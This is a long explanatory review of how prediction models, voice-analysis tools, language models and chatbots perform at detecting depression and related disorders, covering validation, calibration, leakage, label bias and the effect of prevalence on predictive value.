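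Suppose a model predicts whether a patient will have a depressive episode in the next year. One patient, Anna, has chronic back pain, has had depression once before and has visited the practice six times in the past year. Anna and the weights in the table are invented.

| Predictor | Weight | Anna's value | Contribution to z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value (b₀) | −4.00 | | −4.00 |
| Female | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 |
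| Chronic pain | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Earlier depressive episode | 1.10 | 1 | 1.10 |
| Visits in the past year | 0.08 | 6 | 0.48 |
| Total (z) | | | −1.52 |

Anna's probability is 1 / (1 + e^1.52), or about 18%. Without the earlier episode, z would be −2.62 and her probability about 7%. The episode's weight of 1.10 triples her odds, because e^1.10 is about 3, but it does not quite triple her probability.

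A model's weights describe patterns in the data, not causes. In *From preconception risk to perinatal outcomes*, Vai, Calesella and colleagues (2026) built a model of depression during pregnancy and the year after birth. An earlier diagnosis of an anxiety or stress-related disorder was associated with higher odds of depression when considered alone (odds ratio 1.29), but it lowered the predicted risk in the full model (odds ratio 0.92). Anxiety is unlikely to protect against depression. The other predictors probably already accounted for the extra risk, and women with a diagnosis may have had closer care.

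Logistic regression gives a predictor the same weight in every patient unless the researchers add a term that lets it vary. But frequent visits might be a warning sign in a 25-year-old and mean little in an 80-year-old. Boosted trees can pick up such combinations without anyone specifying them. A decision tree sorts patients by yes-or-no splits, such as "more than eight visits?" and then "under 30?", and gives each resulting group its own adjustment to z. Boosting starts with one small tree, fits another to the remaining errors, and repeats this up to hundreds of times. The adjustments add up to a final z, which the same formula turns into a probability. However, nobody can check the result on paper, as one can with Anna's table.

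### Testing on new patients and at new sites

A flexible model can fit the patients it learned from almost perfectly and still fail on others, so researchers set aside some patients' data for testing. Nemesure, Heinz and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive modeling of depression and anxiety using electronic health records*, trained their model on 2,929 French students and tested it on another 1,255. When researchers have less data, they often use cross-validation. They split the patients into, say, five groups, train the model on four and test it on the fifth, then repeat until every group has been used for testing.

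The usual performance measure is the AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random case above a random non-case. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model. Nemesure and colleagues' model scored 0.67 for depression and 0.73 for generalised anxiety disorder. It combined boosted trees with several other methods, and its AUROC was on average 0.08 higher than that of plain logistic regression. That gain may not be typical, since Nickson, Meyer and colleagues (2023) reviewed 19 studies in *Prediction and diagnosis of depression using machine learning with electronic health records* and found that regression did about as well as more elaborate methods.

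The test patients also have to resemble the people a practice would use the model on. *Interpretable machine learning for depression symptom classification in NHANES* describes a classifier that was almost perfect on a balanced sample of 5,000 observations chosen because they were clear-cut. In the full American health survey of 37,959 people, it classified 67.8% correctly, and only 40.7% of the people it flagged had even mild depressive symptoms.

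A harder test is to try the finished model at another site, where the patients and the doctors' coding differ. P Risk was developed on data from practices using one brand of record software, and Sullivan and colleagues tested it on practices using another. Its C-index, a version of the AUROC for outcomes that occur at different times, was 0.77 in the original practices and 0.79 in the new ones. An earlier psychosis calculator from south London scored 0.73 among 13,702 patients at a different NHS trust, according to *Transdiagnostic Risk Calculator for the Automatic Detection of Individuals at Risk*.

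A model's accuracy can vary a lot between settings. *Generalizability of clinical prediction models in mental health* reports on a model that predicts the severity of depression from five variables, including childhood emotional abuse and general functioning. Across nine external samples, the correlation between predicted and actual severity ranged from 0.48 in a general population sample to 0.73 among hospital inpatients. A screening model would have to work in people more like the general population sample.

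### Calibration and the threshold

A model can rank patients correctly and still give them the wrong probabilities. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed rates.

P Risk ranked patients slightly better at the new practices than at the old ones, but its calibration looks worse. In the highest-risk group, 160 patients per 100,000 developed psychosis each year in the original data and only 90 in the new data, although the two groups had nearly identical average risk scores. Patients above the 2% threshold also developed psychosis less often than predicted. Each had a predicted risk of at least 2%, so well over 2% of them should have developed it, but only 1.91% did.

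Researchers can often repair calibration with local data by multiplying everyone's z by a number called the calibration slope and adding a constant. A slope below 1 means the original predictions were too extreme, and a slope of 1 means their spread needs no correction. Recalibration doesn't always work. In *Predicting depression risk in patients with cancer*, logistic regression was well calibrated, but models that used BERT, a language model, to process text still gave risks that were too extreme after recalibration.

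A common training technique causes another calibration problem. When few patients are depressed, a model can be right most of the time by predicting that no one is, so researchers often give the depressed patients extra weight until both groups count equally. Both the POKAL group and Vai and colleagues did this. The model then gives probabilities as if half of all patients were depressed. If the true share is 16%, as in Vai and colleagues' data, an output of 50% corresponds to a real risk of about 16%. This doesn't affect how the model ranks patients, but a doctor who took the 50% literally would overestimate the patient's risk about threefold.

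Finally, somebody has to set the threshold for acting. With a threshold of 0.5%, P Risk flags 84.8% of the patients who later develop psychosis and 31.6% of those who don't. With a threshold of 2%, it flags 41.7% and 4.6%. Sullivan and colleagues argue that low thresholds are reasonable because a false alarm leads only to a few extra questions, though they also worry that GPs will start to ignore alerts.

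The choice of threshold implies a judgement about how bad each kind of error is. Someone who acts at a 5% risk is in effect willing to assess 19 people unnecessarily to find one true case. Decision curve analysis makes this explicit by counting the true cases found and subtracting the false alarms, each weighted in this example as one nineteenth of a case. It then compares the result with those of assessing everyone, assessing nobody or continuing as before.

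### Leakage

Some models perform well because their predictors already reveal the outcome, a problem known as leakage. Antidepressant prescriptions are the clearest example. Most people who take antidepressants have a diagnosis of depression or anxiety, so a model that uses prescriptions to "detect" depression can get an excellent AUROC. But prescriptions don't help the model find patients whose depression nobody has noticed, because doctors prescribe the drugs to patients they already know are ill.

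Nemesure and colleagues made this criticism of five earlier studies. One, *Toward personalizing treatment for depression* (Huang, LePendu and colleagues, 2014), predicted depression from diagnosis codes, medication codes and clinical notes, using data on 35,000 patients of a Californian medical group. To avoid the problem, Nemesure and colleagues removed all psychiatric information, which left 59 predictors from a routine health check at the University of Nice, such as blood pressure, housing and smoking.

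The remaining signal was modest. About 12% of the students had depression, compared with 20% of those the model flagged. For anxiety, the figures were 8% and 16%. The most informative predictor was satisfaction with living conditions for depression and up-to-date vaccinations for anxiety. GPs rarely record whether patients like where they live, so a model using only ordinary GP records might do even worse.

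Whether a prescription counts as leakage depends on what the model is for. If a practice wants to know which patients with past depression are likely to relapse, earlier prescriptions are a legitimate predictor. Vai and colleagues used them this way, counting only treatment before conception. But they counted any depressive episode recorded after conception, so some of the episodes they set out to predict may already have begun.

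Leakage can also come from the order in which researchers process the data. Vai and colleagues filled in missing values before dividing the data for cross-validation, because the secure NHS computer system couldn't handle the reverse order. Information from test patients may therefore have influenced the training data, and the researchers accept that their results could be slightly too good.

A GP who suspects depression may order a thyroid test and book a follow-up visit several weeks before recording a diagnosis. A model that uses the test and the booking is partly detecting the GP's suspicion. Researchers can reduce this problem by excluding data from the last few months before the diagnosis, but they have to guess how long the GP had suspected it.

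### Learning whom doctors diagnosed

The diagnosis that a model learns to predict is called its label. When the label comes from medical records, the model learns who gets a diagnosis, which is not the same as who is ill. If false diagnoses are left aside, then for any type of patient

P(recorded diagnosis) = P(ill) × P(doctor records it, if ill)

Suppose that some patients talk about their mood and others complain only of pain, and that 20% of each group is depressed. If doctors record 60% of the depression in the first group and 20% in the second, a model trained on their records will learn risks of 12% and 4%. With a threshold of 10%, it will flag the patients who talk about their mood and clear those who complain only of pain, whose depression doctors miss more often. Testing the model against the same records will not reveal the error, because the recorded rates are also 12% and 4%.

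In *The Label Is Not the Disease*, Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) measured how often physical illnesses that a blood test can independently detect are missing from medical records. They used data from 186,449 participants in UK Biobank, a research project that tested everyone's blood when they joined, whether or not a doctor saw a reason to. There was no record of the condition for 19% of participants with diabetes-range results, 32% of those with signs of chronic kidney disease and 62% of those with anaemia.

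The researchers then trained boosted-tree models on either recorded diagnoses or the blood results, and used the models to choose which people without a diagnosis to test. The models trained on recorded diagnoses found 23% to 29% fewer cases than those trained on blood results. Judging models by later diagnoses was also misleading. The anaemia model that best predicted who would get a diagnosis was the worst at identifying people who were already anaemic.

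Depression has no blood test, so researchers must choose how to label patients as depressed, and there is evidence that the choice matters. *Whose Truth Is Ground Truth?* (Tonge and Adams, 2026) reports that only one of the 19 studies in Nickson and colleagues' review used patients' own reports to decide who was depressed. Tonge and Adams trained decision trees on the records of 644,387 adults, mostly from American community health centres, using three labels: the clinician's diagnosis, a very high PHQ-9 score, and agreement between the two.

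All three versions performed poorly, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.64, and even the most sensitive detected only a third of the cases. But they relied on different predictors. Demographic characteristics mattered much more when clinicians supplied the label, which would make sense if clinicians diagnose some groups more readily than others. However, the comparison is confounded by severity, because the patients' label required a score of 26 or 27 out of 27 and so identified far sicker people than most clinicians' diagnoses do.

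Even a better label can miss most cases. Smith, Willan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing and predicting adolescent and early adulthood common mental disorders*, linked GP records to a study that has followed children born around Bristol since the early 1990s. At age 17 or 18, 455 of 3,084 participants had a common mental disorder by the study's own assessment. GPs had recorded a current diagnosis for 27 of them. Including recorded symptoms and treatment raised the total to 87, or 19.1% of the 455.

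Smith and colleagues trained models on the study's assessments, so the GPs' failure to diagnose could not distort the label. The models still found only 3.5% to 16.3% of cases at different ages between 15 and 23. This was partly because they flagged only people with a predicted risk above 50%, which few people reach when most are well. A lower threshold would have found more cases. But the models also fit poorly on a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold, explaining at most 12.6% of the variation in new participants. For depression at 15 or 16, they did slightly worse than giving everyone the average risk. The records of teenagers who have told their GP nothing contain little that any model could use.

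The standard statistical corrections for missing diagnoses assume that doctors record the same share of cases in every type of patient. But among people with blood tests in the diabetic range, Jeong and colleagues found that the share with a recorded diagnosis ranged from 20% to 98%, depending on what else was in their records. Interviewing a sample of patients, whatever their records contain, and using the interviews as the label is more dependable. Interviews are expensive, which is one reason the POKAL study had only 90 depressed participants.

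### How good the current models are

The table compares five studies. The model by Arribas and colleagues, which appeared in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2026, predicts psychosis and bipolar disorder.

| Study | People | Outcome | Discrimination | Calibration | Tested elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A multimodal approach to depression diagnosis* | 581 GP patients, psychiatric outpatients and volunteers | Depression now | Balanced accuracy 88.4% | Not reported | No |
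| Arribas and colleagues | 127,868 specialist patients | Psychosis or bipolar disorder within 6 years | C-index 0.80 | Good (slope 1.02) | Only across boroughs of one trust |
| Vai and colleagues | 20,793 pregnancies in specialist patients | Depression in pregnancy or the year after birth | AUROC 0.67–0.68 | Not reported | No |
| Nemesure and colleagues | 4,184 students | Depression or anxiety now | AUROC 0.67 and 0.73 | Not reported | No |
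| Sullivan and colleagues | 1.6 million GP patients | Psychosis within 6 years | C-index 0.79 | Risks too high in the top group | Yes |

Arribas and colleagues' data come from specialist care, not primary care. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI-Based Prediction Tool Flags Psychotic and Bipolar Disorder Risk* reports that all the patients were already receiving care from the South London and Maudsley NHS trust for a mental disorder other than psychotic or bipolar disorder. The researchers used software to pick out symptoms and substance use from clinicians' notes, and combined these with age, medication and hospital stays. They trained the model on patients from four London boroughs and tested it on patients from a fifth, repeating this for each borough. According to a decision curve analysis, using the model would detect three more cases per 100 patients than the usual assessment.

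That is a good result for a psychiatric clinic, but a GP could not expect it. In the trust, 8.3% of patients developed psychosis or bipolar disorder within six years, while in Sullivan and colleagues' GP data, 0.3% developed psychosis over about eight years. GPs' notes also contain much less psychiatric detail. That may matter less than it seems, since The Mental Elf's *Spotting bipolar and psychosis risk earlier using routine clinical records* reports that the model still worked without information from the notes.

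Vai and colleagues' model also comes from specialist care, at the same London trust. All the women had been referred to its mental health services by the time they gave birth, and 15.9% of the pregnancies involved depression. The model identified 61% to 63% of these, depending on the period, but only 21% to 30% of the pregnancies it flagged involved depression. It was worse at predicting which depressed women would need hospital admission or intensive treatment at home (AUROC 0.63). Vai and colleagues suggest using it to decide whom to monitor more closely, not whom to treat.

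GPs might most want a model that uses existing records to predict a first episode of depression, but such models are the least studied. *Prospective prediction of first onset of major depressive disorder in midlife* found only a few machine-learning studies of first episodes, with AUROCs from 0.55 to 0.94. Many covered unusual groups, such as soldiers or people with Parkinson's disease, and almost all took their predictors from questionnaires or interviews.

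The best-known model for general practice, predictD, also relies on interviews. Its developers recruited 10,045 people attending general practices in six European countries and Chile, and interviewed them again after 6 and 12 months to see who had become depressed (*Differential Impact of Risk Factors for Women and Men*). Nigatu, Liu and Wang (2016) later tested predictD on survey data from 29,621 American adults (*External validation of the international risk prediction algorithm for major depressive episode*).

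A version that used only records would have the label problem twice, because the date of a first recorded diagnosis is when a doctor noticed the illness, not when it began. Jeong and colleagues found that 48% of people first diagnosed with diabetes within a year of joining UK Biobank already had blood test results in the diabetic range when they joined. Depression comes and goes more than diabetes does, so its start is even harder to date from records.

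## Assessing patients from speech, conversation and chatbot interviews

Medical records reveal little about patients who have not told their GP about their mental health, so newer tools use speech. Acoustic models score how a person sounds, language models assess the transcript of a conversation, and chatbots conduct the conversation. A language model is an AI system trained on vast amounts of text. It can follow an instruction to produce a written assessment of a transcript without being specially trained on examples from depressed and healthy patients.

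### How a person sounds

People in a depressive episode tend to speak more slowly, hesitate more often and pause for longer. An acoustic model measures features such as pitch, loudness and pauses in a short recording, and compares the pattern with recordings from people whose questionnaire scores the developers know. It outputs a number, usually from 0 to 1, that doesn't depend on what the person talked about.

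In *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool*, Mazur, Costantino and colleagues (2025) tested software from Kintsugi, a San Francisco company that has since closed. Three of the five researchers worked for the company and owned part of it. The team recruited adults in the United States and Canada through social media, paid them five dollars each, and asked them to fill in the PHQ-9 and speak for at least 25 seconds in answer to "How was your day?" They trained the model on 10,442 people and tested it on another 4,456.

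The software gave a definite result for 3,536 of those 4,456. Among them, it correctly identified 71.3% of the people who had scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9 (sensitivity) and 73.5% of those who had scored lower (specificity). The other 920, about one in five, fell into a middle band for which the software recommends further evaluation by a clinician. The published sensitivity and specificity exclude these people. Of everyone tested, about 58% got a correct definite result.

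The researchers also couldn't use the audio from 6,574 (31%) of the 21,472 otherwise eligible volunteers because the recordings were poor. In a GP practice, patients with unusable recordings would have to try again or fill in a form.

Because the study judged the software against PHQ-9 scores, it cannot show that a voice recording is better than the questionnaire. The software also learned to repeat the questionnaire's errors, such as the points that heart failure patients score for tiredness. A voice test would therefore be most useful for patients who won't fill in a form. Its positive predictive value would be lower in general practice than the 69.3% in this study, because fewer patients there would have high PHQ-9 scores than the just over 45% of volunteers who did.

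The software missed a larger share of the men with high depression scores than of the women (sensitivity was 59.3% for men and 74.0% for women), and it wrongly flagged a larger share of the women without high scores (specificity was 68.9% for women and 83.9% for men). Results for people aged 60 or over were similar to those for men, with a sensitivity of 63.4% and a specificity of 86.8%. Sensitivity ranged from 67.4% among Asian and Pacific Islander participants to 80.3% among Hispanic participants, but these groups were small and the estimates are imprecise.

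Mazur and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference between the sexes. Men made up only 27.3% of the training group, and a model may learn to associate deeper voices with good mental health because fewer men are depressed. Acoustic models typically have this weakness because a voice reflects a person's age, sex and physical health as well as their mood. The researchers did not ask about other illnesses that affect speech, such as Parkinson's disease, so nobody knows how the software would score people who have them.

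### What people say in an ordinary visit

Some doctors already record consultations so that software can write their notes. A language model could check the same recordings for depression. Speech recognition software first turns the recording into text and labels the speakers. The language model then receives the transcript with an instruction to assess the patient for depression, and returns a yes or no, a probability or a short report. The main weakness of this method is that the model can only judge what people said. The transcript of a visit about a sore knee may contain no sign of depression, even if the patient is severely depressed.

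*Depression Detection at the Point of Care* tested this approach on 1,108 primary care visits. Doctors at 12 clinics around Puget Sound, in the north-western United States, had recorded the visits between 2002 and 2006 for a trial of communication training. Patients counted as depressed if they had scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, as 253 (22.8%) had. The researchers used GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, so the transcripts did not have to leave the researchers' system. The researchers told the model to act as an experienced psychiatrist and reply with only a number between 0 and 1.

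GPT-OSS had an AUROC of 0.774. At the researchers' chosen threshold, its sensitivity (recall) was 0.739 and its positive predictive value (precision) was 0.398. It flagged about 470 patients, of whom 187 had high PHQ-9 scores, and missed 66 others with high scores.

The researchers compare this with the review by Mitchell and colleagues, in which GPs found about half of the depressed patients, and 42% of the patients they identified as depressed had depression. They suggest that software could catch cases that doctors miss. The comparison favours the software because the GPs had to match a diagnostic interview, while GPT-OSS had only to match a questionnaire score, and the researchers picked the threshold that worked best on the same patients they tested it on. GPs also raised fewer false alarms, with a specificity of 81%, compared with about 67% for GPT-OSS.

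The transcripts were poor. When the researchers checked 92 of them against versions typed by people, they found about 45 errors for every 100 words. They think this overstates the problem, because the typed versions contained notes and placeholders for names, but the audio was also bad. Clearer recordings might well improve the results, but it is harder to guess how 20 years of change in the way doctors and patients talk would affect them.

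It is also unclear how many of the flagged patients had depression that their doctor didn't know about. GPT-OSS did as well with only the doctor's side of the conversation (AUROC 0.743) as with only the patient's (0.736). The researchers suggest that doctors unconsciously mirror the way depressed patients talk. A simpler explanation is that some doctors already knew or suspected that the patient was depressed and asked about it. A basic model that only counted words by category had an AUROC of 0.742, and words about sadness and mental health were among its strongest signs of depression. The software would add little if most of the detected cases came from visits in which the doctor had raised the subject, and the results do not separate these visits from the rest.

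The researchers also hope to alert doctors while the patient is still in the room. But using only the first 128 "tokens" (words or pieces of words) that each patient spoke, GPT-OSS had an AUROC of 0.675, which is a weak basis for changing the course of a consultation.

Patients could also record themselves at home. Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, asked 108 adults to spend a minute each day describing the day's most significant event, for two or three weeks. Six language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, scored the transcripts for five kinds of psychological problem, and the researchers averaged the six scores. The correlation with participants' self-ratings was 0.42 on average. It was highest, at 0.61, for negative emotion, the closest of the five to depression and anxiety.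 The models were worse at tracking day-to-day changes within one person (0.28 on average). These scores may be good enough for research on groups, but a correlation of 0.42 leaves more than four fifths of the variation between people unexplained.

### Why accuracy misleads

A diagnostic interview is a better reference than a questionnaire. *When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 555 American adults who had also had a SCID diagnostic interview. According to the SCID, 81 of them (14.6%) had major depression, 150 had an anxiety disorder and 125 had post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). In the recordings, they talked about stressful experiences, how they had coped and who had supported them, without being asked directly about symptoms.

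Five language models (Llama 3, DeepSeek, GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini) classified each person as having or not having each condition. Accuracy, the share of people classified correctly, ranged from 0.49 for GPT-4o Mini on anxiety to 0.86 for GPT-4.1 Mini on depression.

An accuracy of 0.86 is only slightly better than the 0.85 a program would score by answering "no" for everyone, because about 85% of the participants were not depressed. An earlier paper on the same interviews, *AI-Powered Early Diagnosis of Mental Health Disorders from Real-World Clinical Conversations* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2025), reports two of the models' sensitivity for depression. The table converts its results into approximate numbers of people.

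| Method | Depressed people found (of 81) | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "no" for everyone | 0 | 0 | 85% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 23 | 17 | 86.5% |
| Llama 3 (small version) | 76 | 425 | 22% |

Neither GPT-4.1 Mini nor Llama 3 would be much use for screening. GPT-4.1 Mini had far higher accuracy but missed nearly three quarters of the depressed people, while Llama 3 found almost all of them only by flagging nearly everyone.

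In the 2026 paper, Llama 3 was 80% accurate for depression on the same interviews, with different instructions. The 2025 team had also split the transcripts into pieces for Llama 3 and averaged the results. The wording of the request and the handling of long transcripts may therefore matter as much as the choice of model.

A fairer summary is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for both kinds of error. It is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for guessing or for a program that always answers "no". Across the five models and all the conditions in the 2026 paper, the coefficient ranged from 0.16 to 0.38.

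The same problem affects comparisons between men and women. All five models classified depression more accurately in men. GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy was 0.91 for men and 0.82 for women, and Llama 3's was 0.89 and 0.72. But if a smaller share of the men were depressed, a model that usually answers "no" would be right about more of them for that reason alone. It could be more accurate for men and still miss a larger share of depressed men than of depressed women.

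Accuracy for depression was also 3 to 8 percentage points lower for non-White participants than for White participants in all five models. For anxiety, the gap ranged from zero with GPT-4.1 Mini to 15 points with DeepSeek, while for PTSD it was small. The researchers combined all non-White participants because the separate groups were too small to analyse, so these averages could hide larger differences. Accuracy did not vary consistently with age.

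### Symptoms that the models named and discounted

Each model in the 2026 paper also had to write a short rationale before answering. The researchers counted certain words in GPT-4.1 Mini's rationales to find out why it missed cases. Its rationales for missed anxiety disorder cases contained more symptom words on average than those for correctly identified cases (4.2 against 3.5) and more references to coping, support or normal functioning (1.3 against 0.7). Rationales for missed PTSD cases also contained more symptom words (6.3 against 4.7). For missed depression cases, the main difference was fewer references to problems in daily life.

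The researchers conclude that GPT-4.1 Mini often detected the symptoms but discounted them when the person seemed to be coping. This would be a serious fault in primary care, where many patients keep working and looking after their families while they are ill. It is partly correct to consider how well someone functions, though, because a diagnosis normally requires the symptoms to cause significant distress or impairment. The interviews also asked people how they had coped and who had supported them, so their answers were bound to include signs of coping.

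Word counts may also include symptoms that a rationale rules out. One of the paper's sample rationales explains a "no" by listing symptoms that the person did not report, including low mood, hopelessness and anhedonia (loss of pleasure), which are all on the researchers' list of symptom words. Unless their software recognised denials, a rationale that ruled out six symptoms would count as naming six. That could explain why more symptom words went with more "no" answers for anxiety, depression and PTSD. The researchers also point out that a rationale is not a reliable record of how a model reached its answer.

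### When the interviewer asks about symptoms

Models can make the opposite mistake when an interview is full of questions about symptoms. *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk* (Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open-weight models on interviews that identify people at high risk of psychosis, usually because they have mild psychotic symptoms. These interviews can take two hours and require specialist training. The models scored the severity and frequency of up to 15 kinds of symptom, such as suspiciousness and hearing voices, using transcripts of the first 30 minutes of interviews with 373 people, who were aged 12 to 30 when they joined the study.

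Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, performed best overall, with a sensitivity of 93%, a specificity of 58% and an accuracy of 80%. Smaller models tended to flag even more people, and one with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) flagged nearly everyone. The people without high-risk symptoms were mostly healthy volunteers. In a clinic, many such people would have depression, anxiety or other disorders, which would make them harder to tell apart from people at risk of psychosis.

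Two experts examined the 15 cases in which the model's scores differed most from those of the human raters. In about half, the model had scored an ordinary experience as a symptom. For example, it might rate someone who was worried about being bullied as highly suspicious. The experts also checked a tenth of the written summaries. Of these, 2.7% contained a made-up detail that affected the score, usually a statement that the symptoms were distressing or disrupted daily life, wording that appears to have come from the scoring guide. None of these summaries left out a safety concern.

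Differences by ethnicity and between men and women were small, but the model flagged non-binary participants more often. Results also varied between research sites. At 58% of sites, sensitivity was more than 10 percentage points above or below that of the largest site. Different interviewing styles and small samples may both have contributed, so a clinic would need to test the software on its own interviews.

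Newer models may be more cautious. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, also from 2026, compared ten models with 108 early-career clinicians on three simulated psychiatric interviews. The clinicians watched recordings, the models had transcripts, and both rated 100 signs and symptoms. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro did best, agreeing with a panel of experts on 72% of the ratings and outperforming 64% of the clinicians. The clinicians tended to infer symptoms that the experts did not find, while the models more often answered "not assessable", even for symptoms that can be judged from a transcript (19.4% against 11.4% for the clinicians). Three simulated interviews are not enough to show that either pattern is typical.

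### Chatbots that ask the questions

The simplest chatbots follow a script. Many present the PHQ-9 in a chat window, which may be more pleasant than a form but collects the same information. Generative chatbots use a language model to choose each question based on earlier answers. They can produce a score, a report for a clinician or a ranked list of possible diagnoses. They typically fail by leaving out an important question. For example, a chatbot that never asks about past manic episodes can easily mistake bipolar disorder for depression.

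Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026), in *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, built a generative system called PsyCIDRA from two copies of GPT-5.6 Terra. The first copy conducts an interview of up to 16 exchanges. It keeps private notes on the evidence so far, the topics covered, the unresolved points, the possible diagnoses and what to ask next. It can look up the WHO's diagnostic criteria and 60 pieces of expert advice, such as asking shorter questions when someone is guarded. If the person mentions self-harm or another emergency, the system stops the interview, shows a referral message and flags the conversation for human review.

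The second copy receives only the finished transcript. It lists the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis, notes what is missing, and suggests up to three diagnoses, or none if the evidence is too weak. The report goes to an expert, not to the person interviewed.

The researchers first tested PsyCIDRA on 81 simulated patients, each played by GPT-5.6 Terra from a real medical record. PsyCIDRA's first-choice diagnosis was exactly right in 60.5% of cases, compared with 51.9% when the same model had only basic instructions. They then ran interviews in Persian with 101 adult volunteers. Two psychologists read the transcripts and decided whether each one supported any diagnosis. PsyCIDRA agreed with them in 79.6% of its 49 interviews, and the basic version in 65.4% of its 52. With groups this small, the difference could be due to chance.

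This method cannot detect the typical failure of chatbots, which is to leave out an important question. The psychologists had only the transcript, so they could not find out what the person would have answered. A proper test would give each person a separate diagnostic interview. Mohammadi and colleagues also describe TalkToAlba, a chatbot that assessed 303 people for nine disorders. Its developers compared the results with the diagnoses that participants said they had received. People with undiagnosed illness are therefore counted as healthy, as they are when labels come from medical records.

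In *DIPSY*, Shin, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested questioning separately by creating 345 simulated patients covering 23 disorders. Each patient starts with one complaint and reveals anything else only when asked about it. Five models played the doctor, and the researchers ran the test twice, using a different model to play the patients each time. The table shows the results as ranges across the two runs.

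| Model playing the doctor | Correct diagnosis | Average number of patient answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76–77% | 7–8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70–74% | 11–15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 71–74% | 6–7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 46–51% | 10–12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41–46% | 19 |

Longer interviews were not necessarily better. Llama 3.3 used nearly all of its 20 permitted turns and did worst, because few of its questions helped to distinguish between the possible diagnoses. Each of the five models had collected, on average, only 58% to 73% of the information its own diagnosis required when it stopped, so many of the correct answers were partly guesses.

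*DIPSY* is a good test of interviewing but provides little evidence about screening. Every simulated patient had a disorder, so the test could not measure how often a chatbot would diagnose a healthy person. Real patients also contradict themselves, misunderstand questions and have several conditions at once.

A model that can diagnose patients from a specialist's notes may not be able to gather the information itself. In *Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 the admission notes of 9,923 psychiatric inpatients in China, and it produced the exact discharge diagnosis for 71.7%. But psychiatrists had written those notes and had already decided what to ask and which answers to record.

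### What the review of chatbots covers

Morales Gil, Marti-Estevez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 18 studies in *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* and reached a favourable conclusion. They report that language models assessed depression and anxiety with a sensitivity of 0.84 to 0.93 and a specificity of 0.80 to 0.96. They also cite correlations of up to 0.96 with experts' assessments of suicide risk.

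In most of the studies, researchers gave a language model diaries, medical records, transcripts or invented cases rather than having people talk to a chatbot, so these figures are weaker evidence about chatbots than the title suggests. The 0.96 comes from a test with 24 hypothetical scenarios and no patients, in which models rated how appropriate various replies to a suicidal person would be. One model scored about as well as counsellors with master's degrees, and another about as well as untrained school staff. All three models rated the replies as more appropriate than the experts did.

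Some results were much worse than the headline range. When given women's accounts of giving birth, ChatGPT-3.5 identified only 20% of the women with PTSD symptoms. A separate classifier, trained on numerical representations of the same accounts, identified 85%.

For scripted chatbots, the review mostly reports reliability and satisfaction. In one study, nearly 3,900 people over 65 answered the PHQ-9 through a chatbot, and their answers to its nine questions were consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha 0.90). This shows that the questionnaire still works in a chat window, but not that it correctly identifies people with depression. In another study, 222 of 329 participants used the chatbot and 168, about half of those offered an assessment, completed the PHQ-9. The reviewers rated the risk of bias as moderate in important respects and found no long-term studies. They recommend using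 chatbots to support clinicians, not to replace them.

### How far the results apply to current models

The reviewers searched for studies in May 2025, so the language models they cover are mostly GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The studies that checked models against a SCID or specialist interview with real people used models from 2024 and 2025. Models from 2026 appear only in the tests by Mohammadi and colleagues and Shin and colleagues, which relied on simulated patients and 101 volunteers. None of these studies tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

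Newer models will probably be better interviewers. In *DIPSY*, the three models from 2026 were right far more often than the two older ones. Progress is less obvious when the model only judges a fixed transcript. GPT-5 Mini was no more accurate than GPT-4.1 Mini on depression, anxiety or PTSD in the interviews about stress, perhaps because people who are not asked about symptoms often don't mention them. *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, a 2026 review, reports that leading models still have substantial gaps in consistency and safety when a case involves several rounds of follow-up.

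A better model would not solve the problems with the reference standards. In the studies of voices and recorded visits, even perfect software could only have reproduced the patient's PHQ-9 result. To test whether current chatbots do better than a questionnaire, researchers would need to offer both to ordinary primary care patients and then give every patient a diagnostic interview, whatever their results.

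## How many people are misclassified when a test is used at scale

Even an accurate test can be wrong about most of the people it flags. The share of flagged people who do not have the condition depends on the test's sensitivity and specificity, and on prevalence, the share of people tested who have the condition. When few of the people tested are depressed, a modest error rate among the rest can produce more false positives than there are cases of depression.

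### From accuracy to predictive value

Suppose that a health service gives the PHQ-9 to 100,000 adults, 10% of whom have major depression. With the sensitivity and specificity of 0.85 given earlier, which a meta-analysis cited in *Psychometric evaluation and community norms of the PHQ-9* also found, the PHQ-9 would flag 8,500 of the 10,000 people with depression and miss 1,500. It would also flag 15% of the other 90,000 people, which is 13,500. Of the 22,000 people flagged, only 39% would have depression. This percentage is the positive predictive value (PPV), and the general formula is

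PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The numerator is the share of everyone tested who have the condition and are flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share who are flagged but don't have the condition.

If only 5% of the adults have depression, the PHQ-9 finds half as many cases (4,250) but produces slightly more false alarms (14,250), because more people do not have depression. The PPV falls to 23%, although the questionnaire is the same.

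A prevalence of 5% may be more realistic for a programme that aims to find unnoticed depression. If doctors already know about half of the 10,000 depressed people and the programme leaves those 5,000 out, 5.3% of the remaining 95,000 have depression. The PHQ-9 would then find at most about 4,250 new cases, and probably fewer because unnoticed cases tend to be milder. It would still produce 13,500 false alarms.

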